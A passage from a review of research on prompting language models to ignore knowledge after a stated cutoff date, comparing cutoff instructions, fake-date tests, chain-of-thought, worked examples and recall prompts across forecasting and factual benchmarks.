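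An item counts as a success if its score is higher with the cutoff prompt than without it. For example, a model's normal definition of TikTok might have a similarity of 0.20 to the old meaning and 0.80 to the new one, and the cutoff prompt might change these to 0.25 and 0.75. The score would rise from 0.20 to 0.25, so the item would count as a success even though the model still describes the video platform. The average of 70.0% therefore measures how often the prompt moved definitions toward the old meaning, even if they still contained later knowledge.

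The baseline also has no cutoff, rather than a prompt that only names a date. The results show the effect of each full prompt, P1 and P2, but not how much of that effect comes from the explicit ban.

### Economic growth with a stated cutoff of 2010

Economists have tested such instructions on data that models remember unusually well. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which ExAnte also uses, for the first official estimate of US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They set the cutoff at the end of 2010 and varied where the prompt stated it.

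In the system message, they gave December 31, 2010 as the model's knowledge cutoff and October 1, 2023 as the current date. In the user's message, they asked the model to "restrict your knowledge pool to the end of 2010". One version of the test used both messages, and the others used one each. For quarters after 2010, the results were:

| Where the cutoff appeared | Answered | Refused | Average error (percentage points) | Right about whether growth exceeded 2.5% |
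|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both messages | 13 | 38 | 0.59 | 69% |
| User's message only | 18 | 32 | 0.61 | 67% |
| System message only | 50 | 1 | 0.05 | 98% |

The paper's introduction presents the 98%, alongside 97.6% for quarters before 2011, as evidence that GPT-4o disregards an instruction to ignore later data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* cites the study as having established that such instructions fail. But the 98% comes from the version with only a system message, which states a cutoff without forbidding anything. When the user's message asked GPT-4o not to use later data, it refused to answer about two thirds to three quarters of the questions. Refusal is the right response to a question about 2015, because the prompt asks what the estimate "was" and the model is supposed to know nothing after 2010.

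The results support the narrower conclusion that a date in the system message does very little by itself. The stronger wording also led to refusals, which leave a backtest with few forecasts to score, and it made GPT-4o less accurate about quarters it was allowed to recall. Its average error for quarters before 2011 was 0.27 points when both messages gave the cutoff, compared with 0.11 when only the system message did.

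The 13 to 18 answers that GPT-4o did give are too few to show whether it was still using memorized information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues contrast the 98% accuracy with 40% on quarters after the model's training cutoff, but they note in the June 2025 version of their paper that the 40% is based on only five observations.

### Share indexes with a rolling cutoff

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that this instruction fails. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on different days, and told it each time not to use knowledge from after the previous day. For days before the training cutoff, its average error was 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without the instruction.

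That error is not suspicious in itself, because the index moves by about three quarters of a percent on an average day and anyone who knew the previous day's close could do as well by repeating it. It is more revealing that GPT-4o, even with the instruction, was right about whether the index would rise or fall on 69.6% of days, down from 80.6% without it. No forecaster without later information comes close to 69.6% over three decades. For days after its training cutoff, GPT-4o was right 42.2% of the time.

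Fixed cutoffs had no visible effect. With a stated cutoff at the end of 1999, GPT-4o's average error was 1.39% for earlier days and 0.67% for days from 2000 to 2008. With a cutoff at the end of 2015, the average error was 0.05% for earlier days and 0.03% for later ones. In both cases, the model was more accurate about the period after the cutoff. It had refused most questions about growth after 2010, but it answered freely about an index under a similar restriction.

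Changing the question did more to keep the model from recalling outcomes than telling it to restrict its knowledge. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o to "forecast" the close without giving it recent values, it was right about the direction on 74.3% of days before the training cutoff. When they added the two previous closing values, it was right on 48.5% of days before the cutoff and 51.8% after it. This suggests that the recent data gave the model something to work from other than its memory of the outcome.

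Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even that would not prove the model had stopped using its memory. A model that knows the outcome could give a worse answer because it is imitating a forecaster who doesn't. It might also draw on what it remembers of forecasts from the time. They prove that, without further assumptions, an answer given under such an instruction reveals nothing about what the same model would have answered if its training had stopped at the stated cutoff.

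The argument is a convincing warning against taking a low score as a sign that the model followed the instruction. Some results are still informative, though. Being right about the direction of the market on 70% of days, for example, has no plausible explanation except memory, so a test of this kind can show that an instruction failed even though it can't prove that one worked.

### The fake date tests

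In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, look for violations of the instruction without relying on forecast accuracy. They compare forecasts that should be identical if the model follows the instruction.

Their prompt opens by telling the model not to use any knowledge of the world from after a given date, except for the statistics in the prompt. In one example, the cutoff is May 15, 2002, and the prompt gives today's date as May 15, 2005. The model receives the Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%), and has to give the interest rate a year later. A second prompt contains the same cutoff and figures, but gives today's date as February 15, 2030.

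In both cases, a model that obeys the instruction uses only its knowledge up to 2002 and three statistics, so its forecasts should be the same apart from random variation. If they differ, the real date has probably led the model to use its knowledge of 2005 or later.

In the printed response to the first prompt, Kimi-K2 Instruct forecast a rate of 5.0% and justified it entirely by how the Federal Reserve had behaved in the 1990s. The Federal Reserve did raise the rate to 5% by May 2006. We can't tell from this response whether the forecast came from good judgment or memory, so we need to compare many forecasts under both dates.

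Eliseev and Seleznev told three models with downloadable weights, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, not to use information from after a stated cutoff. They tested 80 dates from May 2005 to February 2025, with the cutoff set three years before the real date, and had the models forecast interest rates, inflation and growth. For each combination of date, model and variable, they collected 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the earlier cutoff, for a total of 144,000.

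All three models failed on all three variables. After correcting for testing 80 dates at once, the probability of such large differences by chance was below 0.0001 in every case. The differences were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. For 2010 to 2012, when the Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero, forecasts with the real date were almost always near zero, while forecasts from the same figures with the fake date were often higher.

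Eliseev and Seleznev also read a sample of the explanations for two dates. For November 15, 2008, with a stated cutoff in November 2005, Kimi-K2 often referred openly to rate cuts and financial stress from after the cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.1 was less open. It drew the seemingly reasonable conclusion from the statistics that a recession was starting, but with the fake date it treated the same statistics mainly as a warning of inflation. For May 15, 2021, most of Qwen3's responses mentioned the recovery from the pandemic as something the model was not allowed to consider, yet its growth forecasts were higher than with the fake date.

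These explanations seldom mentioned anything from after the forecast date. The leakage they reveal is mostly knowledge from the three years between the stated cutoff and "today", not knowledge of the outcome. A model might also have misread the prompt and treated today's date as the cutoff. To rule this out, Eliseev and Seleznev ran a second test in which the stated cutoff and the real date were the same. The models failed again, but in this test forecasts could differ without any leakage, because a model placed in May 2021 may legitimately know about the pandemic and the fake date hides that context from it.

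A model might also react to the year 2030 for reasons unrelated to memory. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by setting the stated cutoff at August 2025, close to the models' release dates, and varying the supposed current date up to 2035. The forecasts shifted, and for Qwen3 they depended partly on the month. The shifts were usually much smaller than the gaps between forecasts made with real and fake dates, but they were about as large for Qwen3's forecasts from February 2025 statistics.

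The tests can therefore show that a model is not following an instruction, but not how much this raises its accuracy. Li and colleagues estimated that separately on forecasting questions. The tests are also easy to adapt. A researcher planning a backtest can run the intended prompt with a real date and with a fake one, and a clear difference between the results is reason enough to distrust the accuracy measured in the backtest.

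## Asking the model to reason step by step

P1 and P2 allow only a bare answer, so the model can't first reason in writing about whether an event after the cutoff has changed that answer. A chain-of-thought prompt lets it do this, usually by adding a sentence such as "Let's think step by step". Each word a model produces depends on the text before it, so the reasoning can make the answer better or worse.

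### How written reasoning can help or hurt

Reasoning can help because it lets the model compare dates. In an example from Asai and colleagues, P1 sets the end of the model's memory at December 31, 2020, and the question is whether El Salvador has adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. With P1 alone, the model answered "yes", leaking knowledge from after the cutoff. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model still wrote that the legislature had passed the Bitcoin law on June 9, 2021, but it noted that its knowledge ended before then and answered "no", as the cutoff required.

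Writing down relevant facts can also bring up information from after the cutoff. In another question, the model was asked when the YouTube Partner Program launched, with a memory that ends in 2004. The expected answer was "never launched", since YouTube itself dates from 2005. The model wrote that YouTube began in 2005 and the program in 2007, and answered 2007. P1 alone had produced the same answer, so the reasoning didn't cause this leak, but it didn't prevent it.

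There is good evidence that reasoning helps models recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 2,000 factual questions, with reasoning switched on and off. Most of the questions needed no working out, and all three models found more correct answers with reasoning on.

Further tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash pointed to two causes. One is the extra computation that comes with more text. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. The other is that writing out related facts helps the model recall the answer. The researchers took a short list of facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement of the answer, and gave the list back to the model with reasoning off, which recovered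 most of the benefit. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise argues that thinking mainly helps a model reach facts it has stored but can't produce directly.

Neither paper tested stated cutoffs, but both give a reason to expect that reasoning will bring up facts from after the cutoff that a quick answer would miss. They also suggest that a memorization check should allow reasoning if the main test does. Otherwise, the check may label a fact unknown even though the model can recall it when it reasons.

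### The ExAnte results

Liu and colleagues found these leakage rates (in %) with the zero-shot prompt and then with the chain-of-thought prompt.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock price a year ahead | 86.6 → 5.4 | 86.6 → 79.7 | 36.2 → 7.7 |
| Event date, cutoff a week before | 67.3 → 59.7 | 60.3 → 68.7 | 97.4 → 97.4 |
| Event date, cutoff a month before | 34.0 → 25.2 | 34.8 → 42.8 | 96.6 → 97.0 |
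| Event date, cutoff a year before | 12.1 → 7.7 | 27.9 → 31.4 | 86.1 → 89.6 |
| Five facts about a Wikipedia topic | 12.5 → 13.6 | 19.8 → 22.9 | 13.8 → 12.7 |
| List of computer science papers | 82.0 → 80.9 | 66.2 → 85.7 | 78.4 → 72.8 |

The gains are small except in the stock results for GPT-4o and Gemini, and Claude leaked more on every task other than stocks. Liu and colleagues conclude that respecting a cutoff takes more than generic step-by-step logic. But the printed prompts suggest that the models may have written very little reasoning, which could also explain the results.

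The event-date prompt calls for the model's best answer "without explanation" but ends with "Let's think step by step." If the model follows the first instruction, it writes no reasoning, and the prompt is just the zero-shot prompt with an extra sentence. The paper-list prompt has the same conflict because it allows only titles in a fixed format. The Wikipedia prompt leaves room for reasoning, but its printed version states no cutoff.

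Only the stock-price prompt clearly asks for an explanation, but it also asks the model to "predict" the price, use evidence from history, and start from the true price on the cutoff date. Apple closed at about $178 on December 30, 2021, so the model would have to predict a 27% fall to reach the actual price a year later. If it assumes ordinary growth instead, its answer will be far from the actual price, whether or not it has taken the cutoff into account. Lopez-Lira and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave GPT-4o recent values of the S&P 500. The drop from 86.6% to 5.4% may therefore be due more to the starting price, or to the word "predict", than to the reasoning.

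The starting price also helps explain why GPT-4o's average distance from the analysts' forecasts rose to $471, since a model that starts from Amazon's pre-split price can't anticipate the split. But splits don't explain why GPT-4o leaked so little, because its company rates were only 1.6% for Apple and 0.9% for Microsoft, and neither company split its shares in this period.

Claude had the same instructions and still leaked on 79.7% of the questions. About half of its answers for Amazon were close to the true price, although the cutoff fell before the stock split on roughly three quarters of the dates, so many of those close answers must have been in post-split dollars. Claude may have recalled the starting price from a database that adjusts old prices for later splits, which would give about $169 for the end of 2021 instead of $3,370. Nobody could have seen that figure then, so the leak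 may have begun with the first number in the reasoning.

Ding and colleagues repeated two of the tasks on small models with downloadable weights. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered average leakage on event dates from 76.8% to 56.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 69.8% to 62.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. On Wikipedia facts, it changed each model's leakage rate by less than one percentage point. It reduced event-date leakage less than either of the other two prompts they tried. They did not test chain-of-thought prompting on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

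### Reasoning added to a cutoff instruction

Asai and colleagues ran a cleaner test in June 2026. They kept P1's ban on later knowledge but replaced its instruction to give only the answer with a format that has one line for reasoning and one for the answer. They also tried **plan-and-solve**, a variant in which the model writes a plan of two to five steps and then carries it out.

They used the factual, semantic and counterfactual questions from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, but scored the counterfactual set more strictly. To succeed, the model had to choose the one answer out of four that fits the stated cutoff. The success rates (in %) were:

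| Model and prompt | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, P1 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 71.0 | 65.4 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o, plan-and-solve | 72.5 | 66.8 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, P1 | 68.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain-of-thought | 70.8 | 71.8 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, plan-and-solve | 63.3 | 69.8 | 36.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, P1 | 80.7 | 66.6 | 61.6 |
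| gpt-oss-120b, chain-of-thought | 77.6 | 63.4 | 61.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, plan-and-solve | 78.2 | 66.1 | 56.4 |

Chain-of-thought halved GPT-4o's success on counterfactual questions. The model gave the present-day answer 71% of the time, up from 43% with P1, so it wasn't just picking answers at random. These figures come from a second, looser score that counts any other answer as a success. Asai and colleagues suspect that the reasoning led the model to retrieve relevant facts from after the cutoff, and that it then reverted to the answer it would have given without a cutoff.

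The same prompt helped on yes-or-no questions about historical events. Asai and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. Average success rose from 72.0% with P1 to 82.2% with chain-of-thought and 75.5% with plan-and-solve. The right answer was always "no", so any prompt that made the model answer "no" more often, for whatever reason, would also have scored well.

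Still, chain-of-thought helped most when the cutoff fell just before the year of the event, raising success from 67.3% to 85.8%. When the cutoff was nine years earlier, success rose only from 74.9% to 82.4%. Comparing dates should matter most when the gap is short, because the model then needs the exact year, and writing it down makes the comparison easier.

The type of question probably explains why reasoning helped here and hurt on the counterfactual set. Once the model has written that a battle took place in 1789 and that its knowledge ends in 1788, it has enough to answer. A counterfactual question also requires a replacement for the actual outcome. In one example, the question is which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, with a stated cutoff of 2010. The tournament took place in Equatorial Guinea after Morocco withdrew as host, and the expected answer is Morocco. Recalling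 the actual host and comparing dates would rule out Equatorial Guinea but wouldn't lead the model to Morocco.

The example also has a flaw that could penalize careful reasoning. The organizers chose Morocco only in January 2011, so someone answering in 2010 could not have known the choice either. A model that checked the date of every fact would have no good reason to prefer Morocco to the other options.

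### Models trained to reason

Some models reason without being asked to. Developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to difficult problems, and the models learn to write long reasoning before the final answer. P1's instruction to give only the answer doesn't prevent this, because the reasoning is separate from the reply.

Gao and colleagues tested two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. With P1, R1 succeeded on 72.3% of the counterfactual questions and o3 on 47.8%, compared with 15.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.4% for GPT-4o. The comparison between R1 and V3 is the most informative because DeepSeek built both on the same base model, so they should have much the same factual knowledge. On the easier factual set, R1 led V3 by 2.5 percentage points. On word meanings, o3 scored 56.8%, below GPT-4o's 74.6%.

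Training a model to reason seems to help greatly on the same questions where prompting GPT-4o to reason hurt. The two kinds of reasoning may differ in quality. The printed YouTube response recalls an outcome and stops, whereas a model trained to reason is more likely to check its first idea. Results for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained to reason, fit this explanation. With P1, it had the best counterfactual score of the three models that Asai and colleagues tested. The chain-of-thought prompt changed that score by less than half a point, presumably because the model was already reasoning. But no study has compared prompted and trained reasoning on the same questions in the same model, so this explanation remains a guess.

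The figures from the two papers also can't be combined, because their baselines differ. For GPT-4o with P1 on the counterfactual set, Gao and colleagues report a success rate of 14.4%, whereas Asai and colleagues report 50.5% on the strict score and 56.7% on the looser one. This gap is larger than the effect of chain-of-thought on any model in either paper.

The choice of questions doesn't explain the gap of about 40 points. Asai and colleagues dropped the questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, which makes their looser score equivalent to counting changed answers, as Gao and colleagues did. By that count, GPT-4o changed its answer on about 99 of the original 689 questions. At least 500 questions must have remained, because the published rates for gpt-oss-120b include both 68.3% and 68.4%, and a smaller set couldn't produce two rates so close together. Even if all 99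 were among the remaining questions, the rate would be below 20%. The papers also differ in the number of answer options (two versus four) and perhaps in the version of GPT-4o. Neither difference obviously accounts for the gap, and neither paper explains it.

### Reasoning in forecasts

Models trained to reason look worse on forecasting questions. Li and colleagues gave nine models a stated cutoff of January 1, 2023, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. They compared average Brier scores on questions that had resolved before every model's training cutoff with scores on questions that were new to all nine models, and measured leakage as how much lower the score was on the older questions.

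| Models | Cutoff instruction | Instruction and chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Three "reasoning-optimized" | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six "non-reasoning" | 0.064 | 0.067 |

Chain-of-thought made the results slightly worse. Li and colleagues report that it narrows the gap, but that was in their test without a cutoff instruction, where reasoning made forecasts worse on the old questions and better on the new ones. They suggest that reasoning interrupted a shortcut in which the model retrieved the outcome. That seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning improves recall, but the questions were different. A model that reasons about a forecast may write about base rates and incentives, which are less likely to prompt the memory of an outcome than facts about the event itself.

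The table also shows more leakage in the models trained to reason, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. The choice of models can't fully explain this, since DeepSeek-R1 is in the better group in one study and the worse group in the other. But the studies also used different measures: a model succeeds on a counterfactual question by rejecting one definite answer, while a forecast can leak even if the model never states the outcome.

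The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate models that reason from models that don't. The "non-reasoning" group includes gpt-oss-120b and its smaller version, both of which OpenAI trained to reason, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason when that setting is on. The other group has only three models, so the difference between the groups may reflect how much each model remembers rather than whether it reasons.

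Asking for dates within the reasoning doesn't eliminate leaks either. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) had two newer models, from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, list dated evidence, reason from it, and then predict share rankings, athletes' salaries or court rulings. Before any extra training, leakage ranged from 2% to 13%, depending on the task and model. These figures count only claims the models wrote down, so they exclude knowledge from after the cutoff that influenced a prediction without being stated.

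In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2026) asked Qwen 3.5 27B which three firms Microsoft would want to buy in the two years after January 1, 2021, and told it to use only information available by that date. Seven of its eight responses named Activision Blizzard, the games company whose purchase Microsoft announced in January 2022. In one, the model's printed reasoning included a plan to avoid mentioning "the actual outcome", but the reply still ranked Activision first.

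Merchant and Levy then strengthened a feature inside the model that they associate with awareness of time, and the number of responses naming Activision fell from seven to three. In one of the other responses, the model checked whether Microsoft had bought Activision, dated the announcement to April 2022, and left the company out because the deal was "not known in Jan 2021". The month was wrong, but the date was still correctly placed after the cutoff. The model then recalled that Microsoft had tried and failed to buy the chat service Discord in 2021. It reasoned that it couldn't know about the failure, so Discord was a fair prediction, and ranked it first. Although the model disregarded the bid's failure because of its date, it still used its knowledge that Microsoft would make the bid.

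## Showing the model an example

A one-shot prompt shows the model how to reason about a stated cutoff by giving a worked example before the real question, whereas a chain-of-thought prompt leaves the model to work this out itself. One-shot prompting relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters.

An example could teach the model that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer and when to give it. The model should recall when the event happened, compare that date with the cutoff, and answer only if the event came first. "I don't know" is no use in a backtest, so the example would have to show an honest estimate instead. The model still has to recall the date of the event in the real question, because the example can't supply it.

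### In-context unlearning

Researchers had already used examples to make a model act as if its training had never included a particular item. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju did this in *In-Context Unlearning* (2023), mainly for privacy reasons. Laws such as the European "right to be forgotten" let people demand that a company delete their data, but retraining a large model without one person's data is very expensive.

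Their method puts the item into the prompt with a wrong label. Suppose a model learned from a film review labeled "positive". The prompt then contains:

1. the same review, labeled "negative";
2. two to six other reviews with their correct labels;
3. the review that the model has to classify.

The wrong label lowers the model's confidence about the review it is supposed to forget. The correct examples keep that confidence from falling too far, since too large a drop would be a sign that the model had seen the review. With only two correct examples, the forgotten items were easier to detect than if the researchers had done nothing.

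Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the method on models with up to about 7 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on small datasets. They then tried to tell from a model's confidence whether its training had included an item. In one test, the model had to forget ten question-and-answer pairs. With false alarms held at 1%, the detector caught 2.5% of the items before the unlearning prompt and 1.4% after it, while guessing would catch 1%. The prompt also lowered the model's accuracy on other questions from 72.2% to 60.3%.

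This method doesn't carry over easily to a stated cutoff. It worked less well when the researchers replaced the item in the prompt with a random one, so the prompt has to list whatever the model should forget. They tried at most 20 items at once and say larger requests are infeasible with this design. A cutoff at the end of 2011 covers every later event, including many that the person writing the prompt hasn't thought of.

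The wrong labels are also a problem. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that making a model give incorrect answers isn't true forgetting. This objection matters more for backtesting than for privacy, where the aim is to hide whether the model saw an item. A prompt that gave the wrong winner of the 2016 US election would replace the true outcome with a false one, but a forecaster in 2015 didn't know the outcome.

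The one-shot prompts in ExAnte don't need a list. They are meant to convey a general rule through an unrelated case, without mentioning the fact the model should set aside.

### Results on the four ExAnte tasks

Liu and colleagues found these leakage rates (in %) with the zero-shot prompt and then with the one-shot prompt.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock price a year ahead | 86.6 → 69.7 | 86.6 → 70.5 | 36.2 → 11.5 |
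| Event date, cutoff a week before | 67.3 → 39.7 | 60.3 → 43.4 | 97.4 → 94.3 |
| Event date, cutoff a month before | 34.0 → 27.2 | 34.8 → 25.3 | 96.6 → 87.1 |
| Event date, cutoff a year before | 12.1 → 16.1 | 27.9 → 35.2 | 86.1 → 66.4 |
| Five facts about a Wikipedia topic | 12.5 → 12.5 | 19.8 → 22.1 | 13.8 → 12.1 |
| List of computer science papers | 82.0 → 80.2 | 66.2 → 80.5 | 78.4 → 81.1 |

Each task has its own prompt, and the prompts have little in common. Only the event-date prompt shows the comparison with the cutoff step by step.

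### The time traveler and the lottery

The stock prompt asks the model to imagine a person who remembers the lottery numbers from 2024 but has traveled back to 2023. This person doesn't know the 2023 numbers but should still provide a number. The prompt then asks for the share price and repeats that "the number is of your choice, just like the lottery example".

The analogy is confusing because the lottery numbers the traveler remembers and the ones they don't know come from different years. It is also a poor model of forecasting, because past draws don't help anyone guess a lottery number, while a forecaster can start from today's share price and consider how much it might change. The prompt contains no example of a price forecast.

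A model that picked a number arbitrarily would almost never land within 3% of the true price. GPT-4o and Claude did so about 70% of the time, so the analogy did not stop them from using the price they had memorized.

The company figures suggest that the two models may instead have sometimes taken the remembered price and changed it slightly. These figures seem to count only answers within 1% of the true price. If so, the share of such answers fell from about 66% to 42% for GPT-4o and from 70% to 41% for Claude. The share between 1% and 3% away rose from about 20% to 27% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 30% for Claude.

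Gemini did better. Its leakage rate fell to 11.5%, not far above the 7% or so that an honest forecaster might reach by luck. Its average distance from the analysts' forecasts fell from $78 to $55, the smallest for any model with any of the five prompts. But the cutoff instruction gave Gemini a lower leakage rate, 5.9%.

### The Costa Concordia and Port Said

The event-date prompt sets the model's supposed date to January 28, 2012 and works through two questions. The first is when the Costa Concordia ran aground, which the model can answer because it happened on January 13, before the supposed date. The second is when a riot at the Port Said stadium in Egypt killed 74 people. That happened on February 1, so the worked answer is "you cannot know the date". Although the prompt is called "one-shot", it contains two examples, one for each side of the cutoff.

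Since the zero-shot prompt already allows the answer "I don't know", any improvement must come from showing the model when to use it. With the cutoff a week before the event, the improvement was large for GPT-4o and Claude. With the examples, GPT-4o leaked on 39.7% of the questions, about the same as with the cutoff instruction (38.0%). Gemini improved only a little at a week, but it leaked less with the examples than with the instruction at all three gaps.

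With the cutoff a year before the event, GPT-4o leaked on roughly 10 more questions when shown an example than with the zero-shot prompt, and Claude on roughly 19 more. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary between runs, so GPT-4o's increase could easily be chance. Claude's is less likely to be. Contrary to the usual pattern, Claude also leaked more with the cutoff a year before the event (35.2%) than a month before (25.3%).

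One possible reason is that the first example shows the model giving a date. The model does need to answer questions about the past, but every event in this test happened after the cutoff, so copying this example can only raise the leakage rate. At a gap of a year, GPT-4o and Claude already gave few exact dates with the zero-shot prompt, so the second example had less to improve.

The choice of dates may also matter. The riot happened four days after the supposed date, so the example resembles the questions with a one-week gap much more than those with a one-year gap. Liu and colleagues didn't vary the example, so their results can't separate these explanations. A fairer test would include questions about events from before the cutoff and give credit for answering them correctly. Under the rules Ding and colleagues wrote for a model that critiques such answers, only the correct date counts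 as right if the event happened on or before the cutoff.

The prompt has two smaller flaws. Like the chain-of-thought version, it requires an answer "without explanation", so the example includes a written comparison of dates but the model can't write one itself. The prompt also contains the answer to the test question about the Costa Concordia, though one question in 304 can't explain the results.

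### Facts about the Second World War

The Wikipedia prompt labels three facts about the Second World War. With a cutoff of 1946, the German invasion of Poland in 1939 and the American entry into the war in 1941 are "valid". With a cutoff of 1941, the German surrender in May 1945 is "invalid". The prompt introduces all three as examples of "good atomic facts".

The example is also easier than the task. Each of the three facts includes its year, so the model only has to compare that year with the cutoff. Many facts about a company or a television series come without a date, so the model would have to recall when each became true.

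The leakage rates barely changed. GPT-4o's stayed at 12.5%, and Claude's rose by the equivalent of about two topics. The share of facts that the old Wikipedia page supported changed by at most one percentage point for any model. But the printed prompt gives no cutoff for the topic in question. If Liu and colleagues used it in that form, the result can't be used to judge whether examples work.

### The paper-list prompt without an example

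The one-shot prompt for computer science papers, as printed, contains no example. It is the zero-shot prompt with an added rule against listing publications that came out after the cutoff. This rule is a more specific version of the original cutoff instruction, which forbade using any later "information".

The more specific ban worked no better overall. Claude's rate was 80.5% with either wording, and the share of its individual papers that were late (33.0%) again hardly differed from the zero-shot result. The other two models' rates changed by less than three points. These results are evidence about instructions and shouldn't count against worked examples.

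### What a single example can show

ExAnte therefore tests a worked example of the comparison with a cutoff only on the event-date task. This particular prompt didn't prevent leakage in three models from 2024. A different pair of events, a longer gap or the reverse order might have given different rates, so the results don't establish how well examples work in general.

Newer models may also respond differently to dates in a prompt. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models economic data for individual months and asked them to predict the direction of the market, with and without the date. Adding the date made predictions for crisis months significantly gloomier relative to those for calm months in all six models from 2026. It had no significant effect in the three models from 2024 where Jia could measure it. Those three had downloadable weights and were not the models tested in ExAnte,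 so the comparison is indirect. A model that reacts more strongly to dates might follow a dated example more closely or recall more of what happened next.

### Tests with several examples

No published study seems to have tested whether several worked examples in a prompt help keep a model within a stated cutoff on real events. The cutoff prompts in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* contain no worked examples, and Asai and colleagues compared instructions, step-by-step reasoning and recall. Two earlier studies of related problems did use several examples.

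In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tried to get a model to answer with facts from a chosen year. They gave Llama 2 70B five examples and then 9,000 questions whose answers change over time, such as which team won the UEFA Europa League. They scored how closely the wording of the model's answers matched the correct answers for 2022, with 100 as a perfect match.

| The five examples | Prompt names 2022 | Score |
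|---|---|---|
| Timeless facts, such as the capital of France | No | 17.2 |
| Timeless facts | Yes | 24.4 |
| Answers that were true in 2022 | No | 27.6 |
| Answers that were true in 2022 | Yes | 27.4 |

The model inferred the intended year from the examples alone, and also naming the year did not improve the results. This suggests using examples that show answers that were correct at the stated cutoff instead of explaining the rule. ExAnte doesn't include examples of this kind.

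However, Zhao and colleagues were mostly moving the model forward in time. By default, Llama 2 tended to give answers from around 2019. A backtest needs answers from after the target year to become rarer, and these results don't show that. When the examples came from 2021, the score on 2021 answers rose from 19.8 to 25.0, but the score on 2022 answers also rose, from 17.2 to 19.4. Some answers were the same in both years, which may account for part of the second increase. For older target years, such as 2010, Zhao and colleagues changed the model's parameters instead of using prompts.

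More examples don't always help with date arithmetic. In *ChronoSense* (2025), five of seven models did worse with three examples than with none on questions about when an event ended or will next occur.

*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the nearest equivalent to a cutoff test, asked models to play characters from novels at a set point in the story. Harry Potter in his first year at school, for example, shouldn't know whom he will marry. The basic prompt already told the model not to mention anything from the character's future. GPT-4 Turbo followed this instruction on 46.5% of 200 questions about the future. With four worked examples, one about a future event, it did so on 47.0%, a difference of one question. The examples seemed to help more with general questions about the character's past, where correct answers rose from 59% to 67%.

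Ahn and colleagues got much better results by adding a step in which the model named the book and chapter where the event takes place. If that came after the character's point in the story, the next prompt told the model that the question was about the future and not to answer it. GPT-4 Turbo followed this instruction on 92.5% of the questions about the future. The model could follow the rule once it was told that an event lay in the future, which it had to work out for itself when it was shown the four examples.

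## Asking the model to recall its cutoff first

Ahn and colleagues' method first determines where an event falls in the story, then gives the model the result. A recall prompt is meant to have a similar effect within a single reply by having the model write a sentence about its cutoff, the facts, or both before it answers. Asai and colleagues published two such prompts in June 2026. Both are based on P1, the prompt from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* that forbids using later knowledge, but they drop its instruction to give only the answer.

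### The two prompts

**Self-Recall** prompts the model for one short statement of its cutoff and the resulting restriction. **Question-Recall** prompts it for one short overview of events, facts or conditions relevant to the question, with their years. If nothing notable happened before the cutoff, the model should write that.

On the YouTube Partner Program question, the model chose 2007 with P1 and with chain-of-thought, but "never launched" with both Self-Recall and Question-Recall. The other options were 2006 and 2009, and "never launched" is the expected answer for a model whose knowledge ends in 2004. With Self-Recall, the model wrote that its knowledge went up to December 31, 2004. With Question-Recall, it wrote that no notable events regarding the launch had occurred before 2005.

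Asai and colleagues also combined the prompts in both orders. With Self-Recall first, the model stated its cutoff and then wrote that the YouTube Partner Program had not launched before 2005. With Question-Recall first, it wrote that "as of 2004, YouTube had not introduced a Partner Program" and then stated its cutoff. Both answers were correct, but YouTube didn't exist in 2004, so the model was clearly still using later information about the company.

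Each step is limited to one sentence to leave less room for facts from after the cutoff, which Asai and colleagues blame for GPT-4o doing worse with longer reasoning. One sentence also adds little delay or expense. Ahn and colleagues list both among the limitations of their own method, which has to generate several hints and replies for each question.

### Results on facts, word meanings and counterfactual questions

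Asai and colleagues tested the prompts on GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b. Recall beat P1 and the step-by-step prompts on all three question sets. The gains were largest on the counterfactual set and small on word meanings.

The counterfactual questions have two scores. The strict score counts only the answer that fits the stated cutoff, while the lenient score counts any answer except the present-day one. On the YouTube question, "2009" would count under the lenient score but not the strict one. Random guessing would get 25% on the strict score and 75% on the lenient one, so a lenient score means little on its own.

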